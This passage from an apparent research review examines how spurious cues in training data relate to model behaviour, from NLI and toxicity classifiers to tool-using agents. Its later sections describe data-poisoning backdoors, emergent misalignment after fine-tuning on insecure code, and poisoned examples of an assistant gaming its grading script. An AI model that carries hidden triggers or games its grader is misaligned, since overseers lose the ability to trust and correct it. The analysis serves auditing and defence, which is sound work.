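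GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that each pattern's code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty rules. The program then discarded failures and near-duplicates, leaving 172 rules.

The next stage tests every rule against every label with Fisher's exact test, controls the false-discovery rate, and repeats the test on a held-out 30 per cent of the pairs. A rule must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 for the label. The program then scores the remaining rules by odds ratio, how many of the label's examples they cover, and how often they indicate the right label, and keeps the top ten.

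Hiding the labels prevents GPT-4o from fitting its rules to them, but the rules are not independent of earlier research. The prompt mentions word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule can measure, and four of the final ten rules measure one or the other. GPT-4o's training data probably also included descriptions of MNLI's cues. Rediscovering those cues is therefore weak evidence that the method would find unknown cues in a new dataset.

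### Odds ratio and information gain

The odds of a label are its probability divided by the probability of any other label. The odds ratio compares these odds with and without the feature f:

odds ratio = [ p(y|f) / (1 − p(y|f)) ] / [ p(y|no f) / (1 − p(y|no f)) ]

If the feature and the label each have only two values, the odds ratio is 1 exactly when the information gain is 0. When the feature and label are associated, the two measures can differ greatly because the odds ratio does not account for how common the feature is. A new calculation gives "nobody" in SNLI an odds ratio of 369 for contradiction.

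In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained models on biographies of attorneys and paralegals, chosen so that one gender made up 95 per cent of one occupation and 5 per cent of the other. Gender then has an odds ratio of 361, slightly less than that of "nobody". But its information gain is 0.71 bits, over 100 times that of "nobody", because every biography has a gender.

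### Editing the feature out

For each of the ten rules, GPT-4o rewrote examples to make the rule false while keeping the correct label. The program ran the rule on the new text to confirm that the feature was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the new text without seeing the intended label, and the program kept the edit only if Qwen3-32B's label matched the intended one.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared the probability a classifier assigned to the linked label before and after each edit. They counted a feature as used if removing it lowered this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, each trained three times on MNLI with different random seeds.

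One example pairs a premise about temples in Nepal with the hypothesis that no temple there may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o removed the word "all" from the premise and replaced "neither" and "no one" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown". The pair was still a contradiction, and four of the ten rules no longer applied. But the negation rule lists "can't" and "not" and omits "cannot", so the edited hypothesis still contains a negation that BERT could use.

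### Results on MNLI

The table lists the ten rules in order of information gain, calculated for this report from the published odds ratios and coverage. The calculations assume that the labels are equally common and that each rule's feature does not help distinguish between the two labels it is not linked to.

| The rule is true if | Linked label | Odds ratio | Gain (bits) | Edited pairs | Average drop for BERT (points) | Used by |
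|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 0.041 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 0.037 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis has a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 0.030 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 0.029 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
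| Only one sentence has "never", "nothing" or similar | Contradiction | 5.58 | 0.014 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 0.012 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| The premise has "there", "is" or similar, the hypothesis "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 0.009 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| One sentence has a word like "all", the other one like "never" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 0.004 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
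| The premise has "always", "all" or "every", the hypothesis "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 0.003 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |
| The premise has "and", "but" or "however", the hypothesis "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 0.003 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |

By these criteria, BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. The feature with the highest odds ratio was the only one that neither model used, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a model won't necessarily rely on a strong link in the data. Information gain predicted use better than the odds ratio here, since the six features that both models used had the six highest gains. Sample size may explain part of this, because common features also supplied more pairs to edit.

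The evidence about the rule with an odds ratio of 10 is weak. The published coverage and precision imply that it applied to only about six of the 1,500 pairs in the second round of testing, five of them contradictions. Removing the feature lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the features that counted as used, but the test had only 27 edited pairs.

Ravuru and Srivastava report a power of 0.34 to detect an effect of that size, which matches a threshold of p < 0.05. At the threshold they actually used, 0.01, the power is only about 0.15 by a new calculation, and the test would need about 120 pairs to reach 0.8. They consider the result consistent with the model not relying on the feature, but it is also consistent with the model relying on it as strongly as on other features in the table.

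### How large a drop to expect

Matton and colleagues derive that if a model had learned the link in its training data exactly, removing a yes/no feature would divide the model's odds for the linked label by the odds ratio. The derivation assumes two labels, an edit that changes only the feature, and a feature that is independent of the rest of the relevant text once the label is known.

The resulting drop in probability depends on how confident the model was before the edit. With an odds ratio of 2.86, as for negation in MNLI, a probability of 90 per cent falls to 76 per cent, but a probability of 99 per cent falls to 97 per cent. The second drop is about 2 points, less than the 3 that *UNMASK* requires. A test based on probabilities can therefore miss a feature that the model fully uses when other evidence already makes the model nearly certain. Measuring the change in log odds would avoid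 this problem.

Edits can also help correct a model's predictions. When Matton and colleagues reversed the link between gender and occupation in the test data, the trained models ranked a random attorney and a random paralegal correctly only 27 per cent of the time. A weighted average of each model's predictions for a male and a female version of each biography raised this to 93 per cent, close to the 94 per cent for models trained on balanced data. The method works only for a shortcut that someone has already identified.

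### What an edit changes besides the feature

A rewrite that removes a feature usually changes other properties too. In *RATE* (2024), a study of the reward models that score a language model's responses, rewrites meant to change one attribute also altered grammar and tone. A second rewrite that restored the attribute did not restore the original distribution of scores, as it should have if only that attribute had changed. *RATE* therefore compares two rewritten versions, instead of a rewrite with an original, so that side effects common to both cancel out.

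Word overlap is hard to change without side effects. Reducing it requires paraphrasing one of the sentences, which may make the pair harder to judge. This difficulty could explain part of BERT's 15-point drop for overlap. Testing BERT on edits of similar size that leave the overlap unchanged would show how much of the drop it explains.

An edit can also change the correct label by accident. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that five weakened the relation between the sentences, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". If one edit in ten made a pair neutral, and a model with no shortcuts lowered its probability for the old label from 90 to 10 per cent on those pairs, the average drop would be 8 points, as large as several in the table. The reviewer considered all five edits borderline, so the true effect is probably smaller.

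BERT and RoBERTa received the same edited texts, so comparing them partly checks whether the edits changed the correct labels. Removing "no" or "none" from hypotheses whose premise had a word like "there" lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points but had almost no effect on RoBERTa. If the edits had changed the correct labels, both classifiers should have been affected.

GPT-4o also removed several features at once when more than one rule applied, as in the Nepal example. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each drop as an upper limit on that feature's contribution. But if an edit leaves a substitute such as "cannot", the drop can be smaller than the feature's contribution.

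The results for BERT did not predict those for RoBERTa, and both models date from before 2020, so each new model needs its own test. The same edits can also show how retraining changes a model's reliance on the features. Three types of retraining on balanced groups shrank the average drop for BERT by 60 to 62 per cent, so balancing reduced its reliance on the features but did not end it.

### Sentiment words and the limits of a zero

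Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to IMDb and to SST-2, a dataset of short extracts from film reviews. The top ten rules for each dataset were almost entirely lists of sentiment words such as "terrible" and "superb", with mean odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDb. BERT, trained once on each dataset, used none of these rules by the same criteria. The average change in probability was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDb.

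They had expected this result because they thought sentiment words are linked to the label by expressing it, whereas overlap and negation are logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. But negation is not fully independent, since Joshi and colleagues found that removing it often changes the correct label of a contradiction.

Another of Ravuru and Srivastava's results counts against the explanation. They tested rules on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not. Insults express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, yet removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest drop for any rule. "Stupid" is also in one of the IMDb rules.

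The constraint on the edits offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a review reads "The acting was terrible and I walked out". The edit must remove "terrible" without substituting a synonym and keep the review negative, as in "I walked out because of the acting". A good classifier will label both versions negative, even if it relied heavily on "terrible" in the first and switched to "walked out" in the second.

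The test can therefore detect reliance only if the model becomes less confident in a label that is still correct. This happened on MNLI and CivilComments, and it could have happened on the film reviews if BERT had learned to recognise few other expressions of opinion. The zeros show that BERT can recognise sentiment without the listed words, but not that it ignores those words when they are present. An appendix to *UNMASK* nevertheless describes the words as correlations that "models have learned to ignore".

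A different intervention suggests that the model did use them, or something closely related. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's internal state that encoded the eight IMDb features, and its accuracy fell from 92 to 72 per cent. They attribute the fall to a general loss of sentiment information.

### Insults, identity groups and CivilComments

If a group is often insulted, a toxicity classifier can learn to treat any mention of it as a sign of toxicity. CivilComments has labels for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A common measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, with one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments for each identity.

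The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none named any of the eight identities. The ten rules from *UNMASK*, found without access to the identity labels, covered every identity except male and female. Ravuru and Srivastava then used each set of features to build balanced groups and retrained the last layer of BERT on them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

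| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 ± 1.3 |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8 ± 6.9 |
| Rules from GPT-4o without the statistical filter | 65.1 ± 4.2 |
| PMI words that passed the statistical filter | 68.2 ± 0.9 |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8 ± 1.9 |

The rules did as well as human group labels, which Kirichenko and colleagues used to reach 70.1 per cent in 2023. The statistical filter seems to matter as much as the source of the candidates, since filtered PMI words did better than unfiltered rules from GPT-4o.

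The order reversed under product of experts, another debiasing method, which gives less weight to examples that a model can predict from the suspect features alone. Worst-group accuracy was 69.3 per cent with the PMI words and 66.0 per cent with the *UNMASK* rules. Compared with the average for the simpler feature sets, the rules made BERT more accurate on the non-toxic comments about all eight identities and less accurate on the toxic ones. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. The better set of features therefore depends on whether wrongly flagging a non-toxic comment does more harm than missing a toxic one, which worst-group accuracy does not measure.

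### Cues in RewardBench2

RewardBench2 is a benchmark for reward models, which developers use to train language models to produce preferred responses. Each item includes a preferred response and a rejected one. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the proposal and filtering stages on its six subsets, so the results describe the benchmark and not any reward model's behaviour.

| Subset | Significant rules | Example | Linked to | Odds ratio |
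|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal after a prompt about personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Precise IF | 0 | – | – | – |

The link with the highest odds ratio may be legitimate, because a refusal is often the right response to a request for someone's personal information. The opening phrase in the mathematics subset is more suspicious, because a wrong solution can also begin with it.

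In Precise IF, the subset on following exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules passed the filter. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the subset has no surface cues or has cues that their rules cannot express. For example, if half the prompts ask for a short response and half for a long one, the instruction and the length could form an exclusive-or pattern, which only a rule that combines the two would find. The filter could also have missed a weak cue if the subset is small.

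### Deciding which features are legitimate

None of these tests determines whether a model should use a feature. *FiLoRA* compares groups of features that its creators had marked as core or spurious for each task. CREMA-D is a dataset of actors expressing emotions. In it, visual effects and the image's surface appearance had more mutual information with the emotion than small facial movements did. In RAVDESS, a similar dataset, the core and spurious groups had comparable values.

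*FiLoRA* also measures how far apart the labels are with only core features or only spurious ones, and finds little difference. The comparison counts features mentioned in instructions that a language model wrote about the examples, so it measures the data only indirectly.

People can sometimes identify the genuine features easily. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, asked two annotators whether words linked to sentiment or toxicity were genuine evidence, like "wonderful", or spurious, like "Spielberg". The annotators agreed on 96 per cent of the words. Wang and Culotta then trained a classifier to make the same distinction. Given a random spurious word and a random genuine one, it ranked them correctly between 66 and 82 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset.

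Legal phrases are harder to judge. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained models to predict the outcomes of UK Employment Tribunal claims from short summaries of the facts. The summaries came from judgments written after the decision, so phrases such as "claimant failed to" may reveal the outcome. The language model DeepSeek classified the 5,000 most common three-word phrases and marked 200 as revealing the outcome.

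A law professor and a doctoral candidate each judged 30 of the phrases without seeing DeepSeek's decisions. DeepSeek's decisions matched the candidate's on 67 per cent of the phrases and the professor's on 53 per cent, where chance agreement would be about 50 per cent. The two experts agreed with each other on only 73 per cent. With 30 phrases, these figures are imprecise, but they give little reason to trust individual entries on the list. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which could be part of the name of a type of claim and so be known before any hearing.

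Watson and colleagues argue that the list need only contain many of the strong cues, and their experiments partly support this. A classifier trained on the 200 phrases alone averaged an F-measure of 56.1 per cent over the three possible outcomes, compared with 62.3 for one trained on all 5,000 phrases and about 51 for legal experts who read the same summaries. Removing the 200 phrases from the test texts lowered the full classifier's score to 60.9, so it relied on them to some degree.

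A classifier retrained without the phrases that DeepSeek marked as revealing the outcome scored 61.6. Watson and colleagues conclude that the summaries contain useful information besides the leaked outcomes. That may be true, but the score could also depend on revealing phrases that DeepSeek missed.

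## Cues in agent training and fine-tuning: strong, rare and constant

The experiments so far used classifiers that chose from a short list of labels. Developers also train language models to use tools and imitate example answers, and cues in that training can affect how a model behaves on unrelated requests. If a cue's information gain predicted the size of these effects, an auditor could find dangerous cues before training begins. We can check this using recent experiments on strong cues, very rare cues, and properties that every training example shares. The experiments report model behavior but not information gain, so every figure in bits below is a new calculation.

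### An answer format that prompts web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, where a search helps, and half were mathematical, where Python helps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

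Every factual question also came with a cue, an instruction to put the final answer between two tags. The cue is irrelevant to whether a question requires a search. The team tested whether the model had linked the cue to searching by giving it new mathematics questions with and without the cue and comparing how often it searched. They then repeated the training with weaker links between the cue and the search tool. In the table, agreement is the share of training questions with the cue that were paired with the search tool.

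| Agreement | Gain about the kind of question (bits) | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The mathematics training questions come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of word problems that the model did not train on. The gains are calculated as if half of all questions have the cue. This is true at 100 per cent agreement, but Yang and colleagues do not give the group sizes for the other rows. If every factual question kept the cue and some mathematics questions gained it, the gain would be 0.55 bits at 80 per cent agreement and 0.37 bits at 70 per cent. With either set of group sizes, the gain shrinks gradually, while the effect disappears between one row and the next.

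Yang and colleagues call this a threshold, but its position is uncertain because they trained only one model at each level. The 2.1 points at 50 per cent agreement, where the cue provides no information, suggest that differences of about two points are noise. Even so, the gain predicts the effect poorly. At 70 per cent agreement, the gain is 18 times that of "nobody" in SNLI and far too high to be chance with 1,000 questions, but the model did not learn the shortcut. Between 80 and 90 per cent, the gain nearly doubles but the effect barely changes.

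### Equal gains with unequal effects

At 100 per cent agreement, any cue has an information gain of 1 bit, whichever half of the questions it accompanies. Yang and colleagues tested six such cues. A made-up web index number on the factual questions raised searches by 19.9 points on DeepMath and 39.2 on GSM8K. A "reference" tag raised them by 7.7 and 20.1 points. Three cues that suggested programming, such as a notebook cell header, accompanied the mathematics questions instead. They raised Python use on factual questions by at most about five points, and models trained without any cue showed similar differences.

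Yang and colleagues attribute this to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but hardly changed in mathematics. When they moved the programming cues to the factual questions, searches on mathematics questions rose by no more than 3.5 points. They conclude that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool well, and that the link is stronger when the cue's meaning suits the tool. However, because the model learned only one of the two tasks, the experiment can't separate the effect of competence from other differences between searching and programming.

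Information gain does not capture these differences because it describes the questions, while the model learns from rewards. If calling Python hardly changes the chance of a correct answer, the reward does little to teach the model to link any cue to Python. An auditor with training logs could instead calculate how much information the cue provides about which tool calls earned a reward.

The team also removed the shortcut without changing the questions. They subtracted half a point from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The cue then increased searches by at most 0.3 points, although its information gain was still 1 bit.

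*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why rewarding only the final answer encourages shortcuts. The proof assumes that genuine reasoning adds nothing to the shortcut's prediction of the reward, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. The first assumption is stricter than necessary, because Yang and colleagues' model learned the shortcut at 80 per cent agreement, where reading the question still helps to choose the right tool.

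### Triggers in a tiny share of the data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose that one training example in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that the trigger always determines which of two equally common outcomes occurs. Because gain weights a cue by its frequency, the trigger's gain is only about 0.0001 bits. The gain for "nobody" is 67 times as large, and a ranking by gain would put the trigger below many harmless words.

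Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether such rarity protects a model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added a fixed number of poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor was about equally effective at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger's information gain was lower by a similar factor in the largest models' data, which wrongly suggests that those models were much safer. When the team varied the amount of clean data in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share.

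Multiplying the gain by the size of the dataset gives a more useful number. If k of n examples contain the trigger, and all k have the same one of two equally common outcomes, the gain is about k/n bits and the product is about k bits, regardless of the amount of clean data. The G statistic is proportional to this product, so the result of a significance test depends on the number of triggered examples, as the models' behavior did. A string that occurs 36 times, always with the same outcome, would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a billion candidate strings.

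A significance test can therefore find a trigger that ranks low by information gain, but only if the auditor counts the right string and the right outcome. Pretraining text has no labels, so the auditor has to think of an outcome to look for, such as a sudden change of language. The test would also flag many ordinary phrases, because they really are linked to a topic or a style.

A better test of a suspected trigger compares every example that contains it with an equal number that don't. If the two outcomes are equally common among the examples without the trigger, the trigger's gain in this smaller set is 0.31 bits, about 3,000 times its gain in the full data.

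### Properties that every example shares

A property that every example shares has zero entropy, so its information gain is zero, but a model can still learn a great deal from it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which the assistant answered every coding request with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

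The rate of misaligned answers depends on both the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

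The effect also appeared late in training. Stopping early avoided it and preserved an average of 93 per cent of the models' performance on the coding task. The insecurity of the code has an information gain of zero in all these cases, so this measure can't explain why some models changed and others did not.

Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other had the same insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

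| Dataset | Insecure code | User asked for it | Broad misalignment in the 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | yes | no | yes |
| Secure | no | no | no |
| Insecure for a class | yes | yes | no |

Pooling the datasets makes the constant property detectable by information gain. If the three are equally large and the label is whether an example comes from the dataset that caused misalignment, the label has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The insecurity of the code and the user's request each have a gain of 0.25 bits, and together they have a gain of the full 0.92 bits. This fits Betley and colleagues' suggestion that insecure code is harmful when nothing in the request gives an innocent reason for it.

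However, each label applies to a whole dataset, and there are only three datasets. Any other feature that sets the first dataset apart, such as the wording of its requests, would also have a gain of 0.92 bits. Only new datasets that vary one property at a time could rule out such explanations, even if thousands of examples were added to each existing dataset.

The result in the last row of the table also depends on the test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the dataset with requests for a class. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the questions were placed inside text about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same added text. For GPT-4o, the effect was small, at 0.3 per cent.

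### Choosing the data to compare with

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, define a spurious link by comparison with a model's pretraining text. The insecure dataset was specified to contain subtle, hidden vulnerabilities, so every example combines a task (writing vulnerable code) with a persona (a programmer with malicious intent). The two always appear together in the dataset but are roughly independent in ordinary text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the link spurious because it is surprising given the model's pretraining.

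Suppose the pretrained model expects a malicious programmer in one code answer out of 1,000. Each fine-tuning example then has a surprise of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, but the persona's gain within the dataset is still zero. If an auditor mixes the dataset with an equal number of the pretrained model's own answers, the persona has a gain of 0.99 bits about which source an example came from.

The choice of comparison data determines which other properties stand out. If the insecure answers were compared with general web text, the presence of Python code would also have a gain of nearly 1 bit. When they are compared with secure answers to the same coding requests, the main difference is the insecurity. When they are compared with the dataset in which users request insecure code for a class, both sets of answers are insecure, and the main difference is that only one dataset includes the request.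 A constant property can therefore be detected only by comparison with examples that lack it, and it is easy to interpret only if those examples are otherwise similar.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that a surprising persona changes the model's weights more strongly, and in a more consistent direction, than a varied task does. They fine-tune the model once, find the dominant direction of change, then fine-tune it again from the start while blocking changes in that direction. In a coding model trained on insecure code, this lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.0 per cent to zero and kept 98 per cent of the model's performance on the task. In a model trained on bad medical advice, the share fell from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent.

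The property does not have to be constant. They also fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, of which 70 per cent was right-leaning and 30 per cent neutral. The model's probability of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 34 to 47 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 40 per cent with their method. The model learned to imitate the posts, so an auditor looking for information gain would have had no label to test.

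These results suggest that one direction carries much of the unwanted change, but they don't show that surprise is the reason. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not measure how surprising each persona was. They cite the dataset with requests for a class as support, arguing that it has a harmless educator persona, but GPT-4.1's behaviour with the class wrapping makes that reading doubtful.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona explanation altogether. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to adopt an evil persona produced no such pattern.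 The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer with the strongest correlation, so the link is probably weaker for single prompts.

Li and colleagues also found that a second constant property, format, affects the rate of misaligned answers. They rewrote datasets of advice and conversation as code, and the insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. The rate fell by 52.5 per cent on average. All the examples in a dataset had the same format, so format had zero information gain before and after the change.

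### Clean data that strengthens a trigger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparison data can make a constant cue visible to a model as well as to an auditor. The team told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered 72 per cent of questions from Michael in German, but none from anyone else. Training for equally long on the first 5,000 lists alone had no effect.

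None of the number lists shows the trait, so the closest thing to a label is whether the model that wrote the list had been told to use German. With only the 5,000 lists, every example contains the name Michael, so the name has a gain of zero. Adding the clean lists raises the gain to 0.28 bits, but an auditor could calculate this only by knowing which model wrote each list.

A control experiment shows that the rise in gain isn't enough. Clarke and colleagues combined 10,000 of Michael's lists with 20,000 other examples, and replaced some or all of the other lists with general instructions and answers. The name was equally common in every version. The table compares the name's gain with its conditional mutual information given the task (continuing a list or following an instruction).

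| Other number lists | Instruction examples | Gain of the name (bits) | Gain once the task is known (bits) | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 33.6% |
| 13,333 | 6,667 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 21.6% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 28.4% or 10.4% |
| 6,667 | 13,333 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 12.4% |
| 3,333 | 16,667 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 10.0% or 4.4% |
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.92 | 0 | 0% |

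The two rows with two rates each come from different mixes of instruction answers, some written by the original model and some taken from the instruction dataset. In the last row, the task alone is enough to identify which examples came from the German-speaking model, so the name adds no information. The conditional figure follows the behaviour fairly well, but the plain gain does not change. Results varied a lot between training runs, so small differences between the rows mean little.

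An image experiment separates the two measures even more clearly. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, and on 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The classifier then labelled 9.8 per cent of new, patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent. The patch's gain about the label fell from 0.72 to 0.26 bits, but its gain once the group of digits is known rose from zero to 0.25 bits, because the shape of the digits no longer determined whether an image had the false label.

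Conditional gain has limits too. With 5,000 lists from Michael, the name's gain peaks at 1 bit when there are 5,000 other lists, and more clean data lowers it, whether or not the task is known. Yet the rate of German answers was highest with 100,000. Clarke and colleagues explain the increase with a regression model in which training can attribute a trait to the task or to the trigger, and pays a penalty for large changes. The share of the trait that the trigger evokes in an ordinary conversation is

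L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. In the model, a is much smaller than c because the task is a more prominent feature than a name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants (a = 50 and c = 1,500), L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at 0.03.

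The same effect can make a model misaligned. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After a model was trained on these examples alone, 6.7 per cent of its answers under that prompt were misaligned. When four fifths of the training examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7 per cent, while answers under a normal prompt were no worse than before. Testing the poisoned examples separately would therefore have understated the harm they did when mixed with ordinary ones.

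Dubiński and colleagues found a related pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 25 per cent were misaligned after training on that mixture, and 22.3 per cent after training on one with 20 per cent insecure code. The coding format's information gain about whether an example contains insecure code would be zero if every example did. It is 0.47 bits in the first mixture and 0.72 in the second, so the larger gain went with slightly less misalignment.

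Even a trigger with zero gain can become a backdoor given enough examples. Clarke and colleagues trained a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, only on lists from Michael. It never answered in German after training on 15,000 lists, but after 200,000 it always did so for Michael and never for anyone else. Their regression model does not explain this. Gemma's earlier training may have supplied the missing comparison, since it could already answer people with other names.
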